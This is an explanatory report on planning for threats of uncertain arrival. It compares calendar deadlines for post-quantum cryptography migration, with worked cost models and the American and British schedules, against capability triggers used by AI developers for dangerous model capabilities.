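# Fixed deadlines and capability triggers for threats of unknown date

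## Two threats without dates and two ways to prepare

Fixed deadlines and capability triggers are two kinds of rule for preparing for a threat that experts expect but cannot date. A deadline requires people to finish protective work by a set day, while a trigger requires them to act once someone observes that a technology has reached a set level of capability. Governments have mostly used deadlines for quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. AI companies have mostly used triggers for AI models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Neither threat requires the kind of rule that has mostly been used for it, and judging these choices takes some knowledge of both threats.

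### What a quantum computer would break

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a piece of secret information, can read it. In the older kind, symmetric encryption, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message. Julius Caesar shifted every letter three places along the alphabet, and his reader shifted them back. *Key Concepts in Encryption*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that two people who use this method but cannot meet have no safe way to share the key over an open network.

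Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a matched pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the private key, which the recipient keeps secret, can decrypt it. The owner of a private key can also use it to add a digital signature to a message or file. Anyone with the public key can then check who signed it and whether it has been altered since. Browsers check signatures to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank, and phones check them before installing updates. Because public-key methods are slow, a browser and a website use them only to establish identity and agree on a shared key, then use faster symmetric encryption for the data they exchange.

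All this works only as long as nobody can compute the private key from the public one. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes some trial and error. For large enough numbers, an ordinary computer would need billions of years, according to *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, an explainer from NIST, the US standards agency.

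A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of objects such as atoms. This speeds up only a few kinds of problem, but factoring is one of them. The mathematician Peter Shor found the method, which also solves the related discrete logarithm problem, on which most other public-key systems rely. Today's quantum computers are too small and error-prone to run it on real keys. A machine that could is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* (Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the body that sets the internet's technical standards, cites studies in which a CRQC breaks a standard 2,048-bit RSA key in hours or even seconds, depending on assumptions about error correction. Longer keys are not a practical defense, because a safe RSA key would take up many gigabytes.

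With a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), an attacker could derive private keys, then read messages and forge other people's signatures. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022) lists military and civilian communications, the control systems of critical infrastructure and most online financial transactions as at risk. Symmetric encryption would remain largely secure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises in *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography* (2023) that existing symmetric algorithms with keys of at least 128 bits can stay in use. The vulnerable parts are the exchange in which two parties agree on a key and the signatures they use to verify each other's identity.

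Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) replaces the algorithms at those two points. It runs on ordinary computers and rests on different mathematical problems, which researchers believe are hard for both quantum and ordinary machines. NIST finished its first three standards in 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. NIST advises that they "can and should be put into use now". The belief that these problems are hard could be wrong. NIST drew on more than one family of problems in case one fails, and the White House memorandum calls for crypto-agility, the ability to swap a system's algorithms without rebuilding the rest of the system.

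### Secrets first, forgeries later

Anyone able to tap a cable can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once a CRQC exists, which is called "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a foreign ministry sends a message in 2026 that must stay secret until 2046, and a CRQC appears in 2036. An adversary who kept a copy can read it ten years too early, even if the ministry moved to PQC in 2027, because the upgrade protects only messages sent afterwards. Andrew Regenscheid, a NIST mathematician, said in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* that for information like this, waiting for the machine to arrive means waiting too long.

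Experts disagree about how many people should worry about this. The NCSC argued in 2023 that storing vast amounts of old data for decades costs so much that the attack is worthwhile only for very high-value information. In 2026, the EFF feared a mass leak of old private messages from any service that had not upgraded. If the NCSC is right, most households and small firms can worry a little less, but the attack still threatens governments and anyone else whose secrets are worth the cost of storage.

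Signatures are different because a forger needs a working CRQC to produce a false signature, and somebody must then accept it. Copying today's signed messages gives the forger no head start, so in principle the switch to new algorithms can come late, as long as the people who check signatures stop trusting the old ones before the machine arrives.

Some signing keys last for decades. Banerjee and colleagues mention the keys that sign firmware for long-lived devices, and the certificates that manufacturers embed in hardware such as smart cards. Suppose a factory builds a controller in 2026 with a public key fixed in its chip that a CRQC could break, and the controller is still running in 2040. If a CRQC exists by then, an attacker can use it to forge a signature on malicious software, and the controller will accept the software as genuine because of the key the factory chose in 2026.

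### Dangerous capabilities in AI

The AI threat depends on what the next model, or the one after it, can do, and requires no new kind of machine. A dangerous capability is an ability to do, or help someone do, a specified and very harmful thing. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Holden Karnofsky examines in detail the case of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon. Many more could do so with a model that coached determined novices past each difficulty, for example by diagnosing what had gone wrong from a photograph of their work.

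People also worry about automated AI research. If AI systems could do most of the work of designing and training their successors, each generation might take less time to develop than the last. The harm is indirect. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare for every other dangerous capability, and people might no longer understand the systems they were supposed to be checking.

### Why neither threat has a date

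Asked how close a CRQC is, Regenscheid answered, "We don't know." Forecasts are also uncertain. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, and the average estimated chance of a CRQC within ten years was between 28% and 49%. Each expert chose a range of likelihood, so the two figures are the averages of the low and high ends of those ranges. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) reported roughly 19% to 34% from the same survey a year earlier.

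The experts behind these averages also disagree widely. According to figures in Ivezic (2026), a review also headed *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, six of the 26 put the ten-year chance above 70%, while seven put it at 5% or lower. Ivezic also doubts how much the year's jump means, because with so few respondents and such wide ranges to choose from, two or three changed answers can visibly move the average. Secret research adds uncertainty that no survey can remove. Of the 22 experts who gave a view on it, most thought that hidden work could shift the date by two years or more.

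For AI, it is hard even to define what would count as the threat's arrival. A quantum computer either can factor a 2,048-bit number in a day or cannot, but an AI model's abilities come out of its training, and its developers learn what they are by testing. A model that fails a test may pass it with different prompts, further training or better tools, so a capability can exist before anyone has seen it. Nobody could responsibly run the decisive experiment, in which novices try to build a real weapon with a model's help. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment primer judged that the best models of the day probably lacked the weapons capability, and warned of "fast and hard-to-predict changes". Models have advanced a long way since, and each new one raises the question again.

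The year-2000 date bug was an easier problem. Many programs stored years as two digits and risked reading 2000 as 1900, and everyone knew to the second when that would happen, so a calendar deadline was the obvious rule. The EFF calls the comparison with quantum computers imperfect because the bug also had nothing like harvesting. No one could store data in 1995 and exploit it in 2000.

### The two rules

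A fixed schedule is a rule that requires protective action by stated calendar dates, whatever people know about the threat when those dates arrive. For example, under the White House memorandum, agencies maintaining national security systems, the US government systems that handle classified, military or intelligence work, had to add symmetric-key protection to vulnerable key exchanges by 31 December 2023, where appropriate. The deadline applied whether quantum computing had advanced quickly or stalled in the meantime. Officials can move such dates or press people to beat them, as the US National Security Agency did in December 2026, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

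A capability trigger is a stated, observable level of capability that obliges someone to act once it appears. In AI it is usually the first half of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays development or deployment if they are not. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it. The developer has no such duty for a model without the capability, no matter how much time passes.

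Either threat could be handled with a fixed deadline or a capability trigger. A government could order banks to abandon RSA within two years after a quantum computer first factors a 1,024-bit number. It could also order every large AI developer to secure its models against theft by 1 January 2028, whatever those models can do by then. Both orders are hypothetical, but neither is absurd, so the choice of rule needs a reason other than custom.

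### Four terms for timing

That argument needs four terms, which an old boiler can illustrate. The boiler will fail one day, but nobody knows when. The day it fails is the **arrival time**, the date at which the threat can first do its harm. The **lead time** is the three weeks between deciding to buy a new boiler and having a warm house. For encryption, the lead time is far longer. According to NIST's explainer, moving from a new standard to full use takes 10 to 20 years.

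Boilers of this make usually leak before they fail, and the household has agreed to order a replacement at the first sign of water. If someone spots a leak five weeks before the boiler fails, the **warning time** is five weeks, and the new boiler is installed two weeks before the old one fails. If someone spots it only one week before, the household has no heating for two weeks. Sometimes the leak is hidden behind a panel and nobody sees it until the radiators are cold, so the warning time is zero or negative. The **miss rate** is the probability that nobody notices the trigger before the threat arrives.

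The neighbours have the same boiler but follow a different rule. They will replace it in its fifteenth summer, whether or not it leaks. They never have to look behind the panel, and warning time and miss rate don't matter to their plan. But their boiler may fail in its thirteenth winter, or they may scrap one that would have lasted another eight years.

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let *T* be the arrival time, *D* the date by which a fixed schedule completes the work, *L* the lead time, *W* the warning time and *m* the miss rate. The schedule protects if the work is complete before the threat arrives, and the trigger protects if the warning is at least as long as the work:

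- chance that the schedule protects = P(*T* > *D*)
- chance that the trigger protects = (1 − *m*) × P(*W* ≥ *L*, given that someone noticed)

If households miss one leak in five, and three-quarters of the leaks they notice give at least three weeks' warning, the trigger protects 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of homes. If 70% of these boilers last until their fifteenth summer, the schedule protects 70% of homes. Moving the replacement to the tenth summer would protect more homes but scrap more good boilers. The trigger would protect more homes if households missed fewer leaks or plumbers replaced boilers faster.

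A boiler does no damage until the day it fails, so the example makes both rules look better than they would against the theft of harvested secrets, where the harm is already under way and being ready by *T* is too late. There are also statistics on how long thousands of other boilers lasted, but none for the first CRQC or the first AI model able to coach a novice through building a weapon, because neither has predecessors to count. A schedule needs a date from people who cannot agree on *T*, while a trigger needs no forecast of *T* but does need a sign that appears early enough and somebody who sees it. Which rule does better when the arrival time is this uncertain?

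## Calculating when to finish and whether waiting is affordable

Choosing sensibly between a date and a trigger requires knowing how long the work will take and how long the secrets must last. Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time have to move to new encryption well before a large quantum computer exists. Mosca's inequality compares the years the data must stay secret plus the years the migration will take with the years until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists. If the sum is greater, it is already too late to protect some of the data.

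Most authors write this as X + Y > Z. In the notation of the boiler example, with *S* for the years of secrecy and *T* counted from today, it becomes:

- too late for some data if *S* + *L* > *T*

Suppose a hospital group must keep each patient record secret for 20 years and needs 8 years to migrate to new encryption. Those periods add up to 28 years, so if a CRQC appears 15 years from now, the group is 13 years late. To protect every record for the full 20 years, it needed to start migrating 13 years ago and stop using the old encryption five years ago. Every record it sends before the migration ends will be readable too early, but finishing a year sooner would still protect a year's worth of records.

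The same hospitals send appointment reminders that nobody will care about in a month. *S* is close to zero for those, so the hospitals could wait seven years before starting.

The least reliable input is *T*. If the CRQC takes 30 years to arrive, the hospitals are two years ahead of schedule instead of 13 years behind. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026) describes the inequality as a yes-or-no rule applied to a single estimate, but no single estimate of *T* is reliable enough for that. Using a probability helps a little. In Mosca and Piani's 2025 survey, the average estimated chance of a CRQC within 15 years was between 51% and 70%. On those figures, an organisation whose secrecy and migration times add up to 15 years is more likely than not to be late already.

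### How long past transitions took

The migration time is easier to estimate, because cryptographers have replaced algorithms before. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several cases for NIST. DES, the US encryption standard of 1977, had a 56-bit key that attackers would eventually be able to guess by trying every possibility. NIST introduced a stopgap called Triple DES in 1999 and standardised a successor, AES, in 2001. Many applications kept using Triple DES until NIST disallowed it in 2024, 23 years after AES was ready.

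Retiring SHA-1 has taken even longer. This hash function computes a short fingerprint of a file so that a signer can sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file. In 2005 researchers found that making two files with the same fingerprint was easier than it should have been. The next year NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. Researchers then demonstrated more practical attacks, and NIST now recommends a complete exit by the end of 2030, 25 years after the discovery. Some systems could not switch without losing contact with older ones, so NIST had to allow exceptions.

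Sometimes the obstacle is physical. NIST approved RSA signatures with keys of at least 1,024 bits in 2000 and raised the minimum to 2,048 bits in 2013. Many devices have a fixed key size, so their owners must replace them to meet a new minimum.

Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, attribute NIST's general figure of 10 to 20 years to the number of steps between a standard and a working system. Vendors have to build the algorithm into products, customers have to buy them, and someone has to fit them into existing systems. More money does not always speed up this process. *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (2024) models systems that depend on each other, such as a payment terminal and the bank server it talks to. Systems that have to migrate together form what the paper calls a migration cluster, and the clusters have to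 migrate in a certain order or something stops working. In a complex organisation the clusters also depend on one another, so teams cannot do all the steps in parallel.

The move to PQC is a bigger job than any of these because it replaces every public-key algorithm at once. The new algorithms also take more space. An ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, about six times the length of an RSA signature of similar strength. *Enterprise Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Campbell, 2025) estimates that the move will take 5 to 7 years for a small company, 8 to 12 for a medium one and 12 to 15 or more for a large one.

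The historical figures run until the last permitted use of the old algorithm, but a company that adopted AES in 2003 finished 21 years before permitted use of Triple DES ended. So 23 years is a poor estimate for one determined bank and a better guide to how long a whole economy takes, including those who do nothing until they have to.

### The best fixed date

Mosca's inequality lets an organisation check whether it is late for a given *T*. If *T* could be almost anything, the organisation still needs a way to pick a finish date. The simplest case is a threat that does no harm until it arrives, such as forged signatures.

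Finishing too early costs money. The organisation replaces equipment that still works, puts up with larger messages, and uses staff who could have done something else. Let *c* be the cost of each year of protection before the threat arrives. Let *h* be the loss for each year in which the threat exists and the protection does not. If the work finishes at date *D* and the threat arrives at *T*, then:

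- cost = *c* × (*T* − *D*) if the threat arrives after the work is done
- cost = *h* × (*D* − *T*) if the threat arrives first

Nobody knows *T*, so the aim is to minimize the expected cost, which is the average cost over all possible arrival times, weighted by how likely each one is. *F*(*D*) is the probability that the threat arrives before *D*.

Now move the deadline one day later. With probability 1 − *F*(*D*) the threat has not arrived yet, and the extra day saves a day's worth of *c*. With probability *F*(*D*) it has arrived, and the extra day costs a day's worth of *h*. Postponing is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected loss:

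- *c* × (1 − *F*(*D*)) > *h* × *F*(*D*)

For an early date *F*(*D*) is near zero, so a small delay pays. As the date moves later, *F*(*D*) rises, the saving shrinks and the loss grows. The expected cost is lowest where the two are equal:

- *c* × (1 − *F*(*D*)) = *h* × *F*(*D*), which rearranges to ***F*(*D*) = *c* / (*c* + *h*)**

If a year of exposure is nine times as bad as finishing a year early, the ratio is 1/10, so the work should finish by the time the chance that the threat has arrived reaches 10%.

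Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing the day's demand, loses money on each unsold copy, and misses sales if the stock runs out. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the standard solution. If an unsold copy costs *h* and a missed sale costs *p*, the best stock is just large enough to meet all demand with probability *p*/(*p* + *h*). Here the arrival time corresponds to demand and the deadline to the stock. Setting the deadline too late corresponds to having unsold copies, and setting it too early corresponds to missing sales, so *c* replaces *p*.

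Suppose, for illustration, that the threat is equally likely to arrive at any time between year 6 and year 26, and that each year of earliness adds a loss of 1 and each year of exposure a loss of 9. The chance of arrival reaches 10% in year 8, two years into the 20-year range, so year 8 is the best date. The threat has a 10% chance of arriving before then, with an average of one year of exposure, which adds 0.1 × 1 × 9 = 0.9 to the expected loss. It has a 90% chance of arriving later, with an average of nine years of earliness, which adds 0.9 × 9 × 1 = 8.1, for a total of 9.0.

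| Work finishes in | Expected cost of exposure | Expected cost of earliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Year 8 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Year 10 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Year 16 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| Year 26 | 90.0 | 0 | 90.0 |

Setting the deadline at year 16, the threat's average arrival time, leads to nearly three times the loss of setting it at year 8. Missing the best date by two years in either direction adds only 1 to the loss.

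The best date depends heavily on how bad a year of exposure is compared with a year of earliness. If the two were equally bad, the best date would be year 16. If exposure were 99 times as bad, it would be shortly after the start of year 6. The calculation also works backwards. Gupta and Rana (2026) point out in *GAUGE* that any published deadline implies a judgment about probability, even if the people who set it never made one. In this example, a government that chose year 11 would be accepting a 25% chance of being late, which makes sense only if a year of exposure is three times as bad as a year of earliness.

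The loss of 9.0 comes entirely from not knowing *T*. A government certain that the threat would arrive in year 16 could finish in year 16 and lose nothing. If the possible arrival times covered only four years instead of 20, the loss at the best date would be 1.8, whether those four years began in year 6 or year 60.

### What a trigger has to beat

A government could also wait for a sign and start work when it appears. Keep the same costs and let the lead time be five years. The cost now depends on how much warning the sign gives:

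| Warning time | Work finishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, noticed at arrival | 5 years after arrival | 45 |
| 2 years | 3 years after arrival | 27 |
| 4 years | 1 year after arrival | 9 |
| 6 years | 1 year before arrival | 1 |
| 10 years | 5 years before arrival | 5 |

With two years' warning, the trigger costs 27, three times as much as the best fixed date, even if nobody ever misses the sign. Better monitoring would not help, because the sign comes too late to finish the work in time.

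With six years' warning the trigger costs only 1 when someone sees it. If people first notice the threat when it arrives, the cost is 45. For a miss rate *m*, the expected cost is:

- (1 − *m*) × 1 + *m* × 45 = 1 + 44*m*

This is below 9.0 when *m* is less than 8/44, or about 18%. So a government that expects six years' warning should prefer the trigger if it is confident of catching the sign at least five times out of six, and should otherwise set a date.

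An average warning of six years is not good enough if the warning is equally likely to be two years or ten. The trigger then costs 27 half the time and 5 the other half, or 16 on average, even though nobody ever misses the sign. With a ten-year warning, the extra years save nothing and add some cost for being early.

Uncertainty about when a threat will arrive therefore makes a fixed deadline less useful, but it doesn't weaken a trigger as long as the warning is early and reliable. For a threat that could arrive at any time in the next century, a trigger works better than a deadline if some visible step always comes well before the danger. If there is no such step, a deadline is needed even if it will be poorly timed.

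A shorter lead time changes the comparison even if nobody learns more about the threat. If the government could do the work in three years, a two-year warning would leave one year of exposure and cost 9, the same as the best date. If it could do the work in two years, the cost would be zero. Crypto-agility is therefore worth as much as extra warning to an organisation that wants to rely on a trigger.

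An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model before release can hold the model back until the safeguards are ready, an option nobody has against a foreign quantum computer. The lead time then no longer has to fit inside the warning time, and any shortfall means lost sales instead of exposure. This helps only with the developer's own model, and only while nobody steals it. If a rival releases a model with the same capability, exposure begins even if the safeguards aren't ready.

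### Secrets that must last

The comparison changes if an adversary is already recording the government's encrypted messages to decrypt later ("harvest now, decrypt later"). If those messages must stay secret for ten years, the adversary gains up to ten years of still-sensitive traffic when the CRQC appears.

The trigger with six years' warning, which looked good for signatures, fails badly here. The government finishes the work one year before the machine arrives, so the last year of traffic is safe but the adversary can read the nine years before it. To protect everything, the government would need 15 years' warning, ten for the secrecy and five for the work. This is Mosca's inequality with the warning time in place of the arrival time.

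A fixed date does better than the trigger, but the best date has already passed. To be safe, the government has to finish ten years before the arrival, so every date in the earlier calculation moves ten years earlier, and year 8 becomes two years ago. The government should therefore finish as soon as possible, which for a five-year job means year 5. If each year of readable traffic counts as a loss of 9, finishing in year 5 has an expected loss of 21.25, against 81 for the trigger.

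The best-date formula also gives the arrival time to use in Mosca's inequality. It is the time at which the chance of arrival reaches *c*/(*c* + *h*), which here is year 8. The inequality compares this with 10 + 5 = 15 years, so the organisation should have started seven years ago. Using the average arrival time, year 16, would wrongly suggest that it had a year to spare.

Shaw does a similar calculation for individual datasets. In simplified form, the quantum cost of delaying migration by one year is the value of the new data sent that year, multiplied by the share an adversary can record and by the chance that a CRQC arrives while the data is still sensitive. The full version also accounts for the chance that an ordinary hacker steals the data first, in which case the quantum computer causes no further loss.

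Shaw applied this to four public software systems, assuming inputs based on their documentation. In MOSIP, a national identity platform, enrolment centres send packets of registration data that may have to stay secret for 50 years. A year's delay in protecting them cost about $800,000 in expected quantum losses, compared with $10,000 from ordinary breaches. In a banking system whose records stay sensitive for 5 to 15 years, the quantum risk raised the cost of delay but did not change which data to protect first. In a demonstration web shop, the quantum risk never exceeded the risk from ordinary breaches.

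The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumptions, but one result depends little on them. For secrets that must be kept for 30 to 50 years, the arrival date hardly matters. On almost any forecast the machine will exist while they still need protecting, so each year of delay exposes roughly another year's worth of recordable data. A government with such secrets can start work without first agreeing on *T*.

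Shaw also cites a 2026 study by Blanco-Romero and colleagues that contradicts the NCSC's view that storage costs limit harvesting. They argue that storage is cheap and the hard part is getting access to the traffic. If they are right, ordinary data that crosses an exposed cable is at more risk than the NCSC thought.

A single deadline cannot be right for everyone, because some data must stay secret for longer than other data. Gupta and Rana show that the same date implies a small risk for short-lived data and a much larger one for data that must stay secret for decades. An organisation with both kinds should move the long-lived secrets first, even if the official deadline is far off.

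### The value of waiting

Besides saving the yearly cost of early protection, waiting can bring information. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) explains why a firm may be right to put off an investment that looks profitable today. If the firm cannot get its money back and conditions may change, investing now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance option value.

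Migration has this feature. Suppose replacing a bank's encryption costs 100, and there is a 20% chance that researchers will break the new algorithm within two years. A bank that migrates now would then have to pay for a second migration, so its expected cost is 120. A bank that waits two years can choose an algorithm that is still unbroken and pay 100. Waiting therefore saves an expected 20, and makes sense if two more years of exposure cost less than that. These figures are also invented, and NIST advises starting to use its standards now.

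Information about the arrival time can be valuable too. In the worked example, the best date cost 9.0 because the threat could arrive at any time in a 20-year range. If research could show which four-year part of that range the threat would arrive in, the cost would fall to 1.8. A government should be willing to pay up to 7.2 for that knowledge, as long as it came before the work had to start. If the best finish date is year 8 and the work takes five years, the government loses nothing by waiting until year 3 to start, but it would lose a lot by waiting until year 7.

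Gupta and Rana treat migration as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches a changing situation and has to pick the moment to act. The planner updates the probability that a CRQC will arrive as evidence comes in, and under the paper's assumptions the best policy is to act once that probability crosses a threshold. When the arrival time is known for certain, this rule reduces to Mosca's inequality. The best policy therefore looks more like a trigger than a date, but the trigger is a forecast instead of an observed capability, so the policy works only as well as the forecasts do.

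The case for waiting assumes that nothing important is lost in the meantime, which is false when an adversary is harvesting data. Shaw reports a 2026 study in which Baradziej compared several ways to time a migration, including one based on option values. Baradziej found that when an adversary is recording traffic, delay gradually reduces the benefit that waiting was supposed to preserve. If the bank waits two years for a better algorithm, the adversary will still have the messages it copied during that time.

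Climate economists face the same problem. Spending on clean technology is hard to undo, which favours waiting, but warming is also hard to undo, which favours acting early. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* finds that irreversible climate change adds an option value to early action as long as the irreversibility has some chance of mattering. The effect on policy is smaller when the investments are also hard to reverse.

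An organisation can make its investment in encryption easier to reverse. If the bank first built systems in which swapping an algorithm costs 10 instead of 100, the risk of a broken algorithm would add only 2 to its expected bill. Waiting would then be worth 2 instead of 20, so almost any secret would justify moving now. Crypto-agility makes a trigger more usable by shortening the lead time, but it also removes much of the reason to wait.

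### Limits of the calculation

The best-date formula requires a known probability distribution. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) studies sellers who lack one and have to learn from past sales. This is hard because when the newspapers sell out, the seller doesn't learn how many more customers would have come. A government planning for the first CRQC has even less information, since there are no earlier arrivals to learn from.

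The calculation also needs the chance of an unusually early arrival, which is the part of the distribution that experts know least about. The best date depends on this chance when exposure is very harmful. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a secret programme will produce the threat in the next six years, and otherwise the old range from year 6 to year 26 applies. The median arrival time moves from year 16 to year 13.5, but the best date moves from year 8 to year 3.

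Real forecasts leave the same gap. Shaw fitted one curve to the high average from the 2025 survey and another to the low average. The chance of a CRQC reaches 10% after about 2.7 years on the first curve and 5.5 years on the second. Shaw used only the experts' answers for 10 and 15 years, so the early part of each curve depends as much on the type of curve Shaw chose as on those answers. Seven experts put the ten-year chance at 5% or lower, so their estimates would not reach 10% until after year 10.

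Losses may not grow in proportion to time either, though the formula counts the second year of exposure as equal to the first. *Non-parametric generalised newsvendor model* (2021) reviews versions in which the cost of a shortage grows with the square of its size, and these have different solutions. An attacker with a new CRQC might do most of the damage in the first week by forging a few very valuable signatures. Or the damage might start small and grow as more people gained access to the machine.

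The method is least suited to catastrophes because it minimises the average cost. That is reasonable for a newsvendor, who can make up Monday's loss on Tuesday. But a government has only one chance to prepare for the first AI model able to help someone cause a pandemic, so a low average cost would be of little help if its preparations failed.

A single very large loss can change the result even when options are compared by average cost. In the example without long-lived secrets, adding a one-off loss of 20 if the threat arrives before the work is done is enough to move the best date from year 8 to year 6, which is before any possible arrival and costs 10. If the one-off loss is 1,000, that date still costs 10, because the work is finished before the threat can arrive. The trigger with six years' warning then beats the date only if its miss rate is below about 0.9%, whereas 18% was low enough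 before.

The fixed date looks safe here only because the example assumes the threat cannot arrive before year 6. A 1% chance of an earlier arrival would double the expected cost of that date, from 10 to 20, through the one-off loss alone. Finishing earlier would reduce the risk, but the five-year lead time makes any date before year 5 impossible.

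## How the American and British schedules set fixed dates

A government that sets a deadline must also decide who has to act, what counts as finished and what happens to anyone who misses it. The American and British governments both chose 2035, but they answered these questions very differently.

### A goal with a loose end and strict early steps

The White House set the American date at 2035. National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10), titled *Memorandum on Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (Biden, 2022), gave federal agencies the goal of removing "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible" by then.

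That wording gives agencies a lot of leeway, because a goal is weaker than an order and Biden did not define "feasible". An agency still running RSA on half its systems in 2036 could argue that it had done all its budget allowed. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing 2035, makes every instruction depend on funding from Congress, and gives nobody a right to sue the government over it.

The earlier steps are much firmer:

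- By May 2023, and every year after that, the head of each civilian agency had to deliver an inventory of systems that a CRQC could break.
- By the same month, agencies running national security systems had to document every use of vulnerable cryptography and report it to the NSA.
- By 18 October 2023, and every year after that, the National Cyber Director, a White House official, had to report on the civilian agencies' progress and estimate the funding they needed.
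- Within 90 days of the first PQC standards, NIST had to propose a timetable for retiring the old algorithms.
- Within a year of those standards, the White House budget office had to require each civilian agency to write an upgrade plan.

The feasibility qualifier greatly weakens the final date because nobody can check whether an agency has done as much as is feasible. It hardly weakens the early steps, since anyone can check whether an inventory has arrived. NIST's timing can also be checked: it published its standards on 13 August 2024 and its draft timetable 91 days later, on 12 November. For national security systems, the head of an agency can also authorise exceptions, which must then appear in the agency's yearly plan.

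Biden also limited early adoption. Until NIST finished its standards, civilian agencies could test commercial PQC products but could not buy them for working systems. An agency that bought early might have paid for an algorithm that NIST later changed or rejected, so the government judged that more information was worth some delay.

### Dates for each kind of product

The NSA, which sets the cryptographic rules for national security systems, turned the goal into dates that an engineer could use. NSA's *Announcing the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2022) named the algorithms these systems would have to adopt, a set known as CNSA 2.0, and gave a timetable for each type of product:

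| Product | Support and prefer the new algorithms by | Use only the new algorithms by |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware signing | 2025 | 2030 |
| Web browsers, web servers and cloud services | 2025 | 2033 |
| Networking equipment such as routers | 2026 | 2030 |
| Operating systems | 2027 | 2033 |
| Small constrained devices and large certificate systems | 2030 | 2033 |
| Custom applications and old equipment | No date | 2033, by update or replacement |

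Between the two dates, a product may still use an old algorithm when the machine at the other end knows no other.

Firmware signing comes first because manufacturers often fix the method of checking signatures in a device for its whole life, which is also why the factory's controller was so hard to protect. It could also start sooner because NIST had already standardised two signature methods suited to firmware, while the standards for ML-KEM and ML-DSA were still two years away. The NSA announced its other choices before those standards existed so that vendors could start building and buyers would know what to ask for.

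A later policy for national security systems put three dates on top of this timetable. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains them:

- From 1 January 2027, everything newly bought for these systems must comply with CNSA 2.0.
- By 31 December 2030, agencies must phase out equipment and services that cannot support it.
- By 31 December 2031, agencies must actually use the new algorithms.

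All three include the words "unless otherwise noted", and the NSA can approve exceptions in writing. Products that had already passed its security checks keep their approval until it expires. But the new policy cancelled eight years of earlier waivers. Owners of systems that did not meet the previous standard had six months to comply with the new one, or 90 days to request another waiver.

The NSA can enforce these dates because commercial security products must be validated before they can protect a national security system, and validation will generally require CNSA 2.0. The officials who approve systems for use must also report any deviation to the NSA. Missing a date therefore puts an agency's system approval at risk and loses a vendor the sale. The rules are mandatory only for national security systems, but the NSA expects some other companies to follow them because their products have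 to work with those systems.

### Why a purchasing rule binds harder

Suppose a military agency owns 8,000 routers that each last eight years, so it replaces 1,000 a year. If it buys only compliant routers from January 2027, it will have replaced 4,000 on its normal schedule by the end of 2030, and will then have to upgrade or scrap the other 4,000. Without the purchasing rule, it could keep buying old models until the end of 2030, and would then have to upgrade or scrap all 8,000 at once, including some with nearly eight years of use left.

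It also holds people accountable while they are still in their posts. A director who ignores a 2035 goal in 2027 will probably have moved on before anyone asks about it, but a purchasing officer who buys noncompliant routers in 2027 breaks a rule that day, and the product's validation record shows it. The vendor of those routers is also affected immediately, because it loses sales to competitors.

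A purchasing rule does not affect equipment that nobody replaces, so the NSA also needs the 2030 date. The rule also fails if there is nothing suitable to buy. In slides for a March 2026 conference, nine months before the rule took effect, Stern (2026) was still asking vendors to "enable us to hit our 2027 acquisition requirements" by committing to plans for the change.

### The British milestones

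Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its dates in March 2025. NCSC's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* is mainly for large organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and companies with custom-built technology. It divides the work into three stages:

- **By 2028**, find every system and service that depends on vulnerable cryptography, write a first migration plan and tell suppliers what the organisation will need.
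- **By 2031**, finish the most urgent migrations, prepare the infrastructure for the rest and turn the first plan into a thorough one.
- **By 2035**, complete the migration of all systems, services and products.

Small firms that use ordinary browsers, phones and laptops have much less to do. NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration* told them to expect the change as part of their suppliers' normal upgrades.

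The NCSC's schedule is guidance. The NCSC calls the dates "indicative timelines", attaches no penalty to them and does not ask anyone to apply for an exception. Its list of strategies for an individual system includes tolerating the risk, which means running the system without protection. A company could therefore leave an old production line unprotected in 2035 without breaking any rule.

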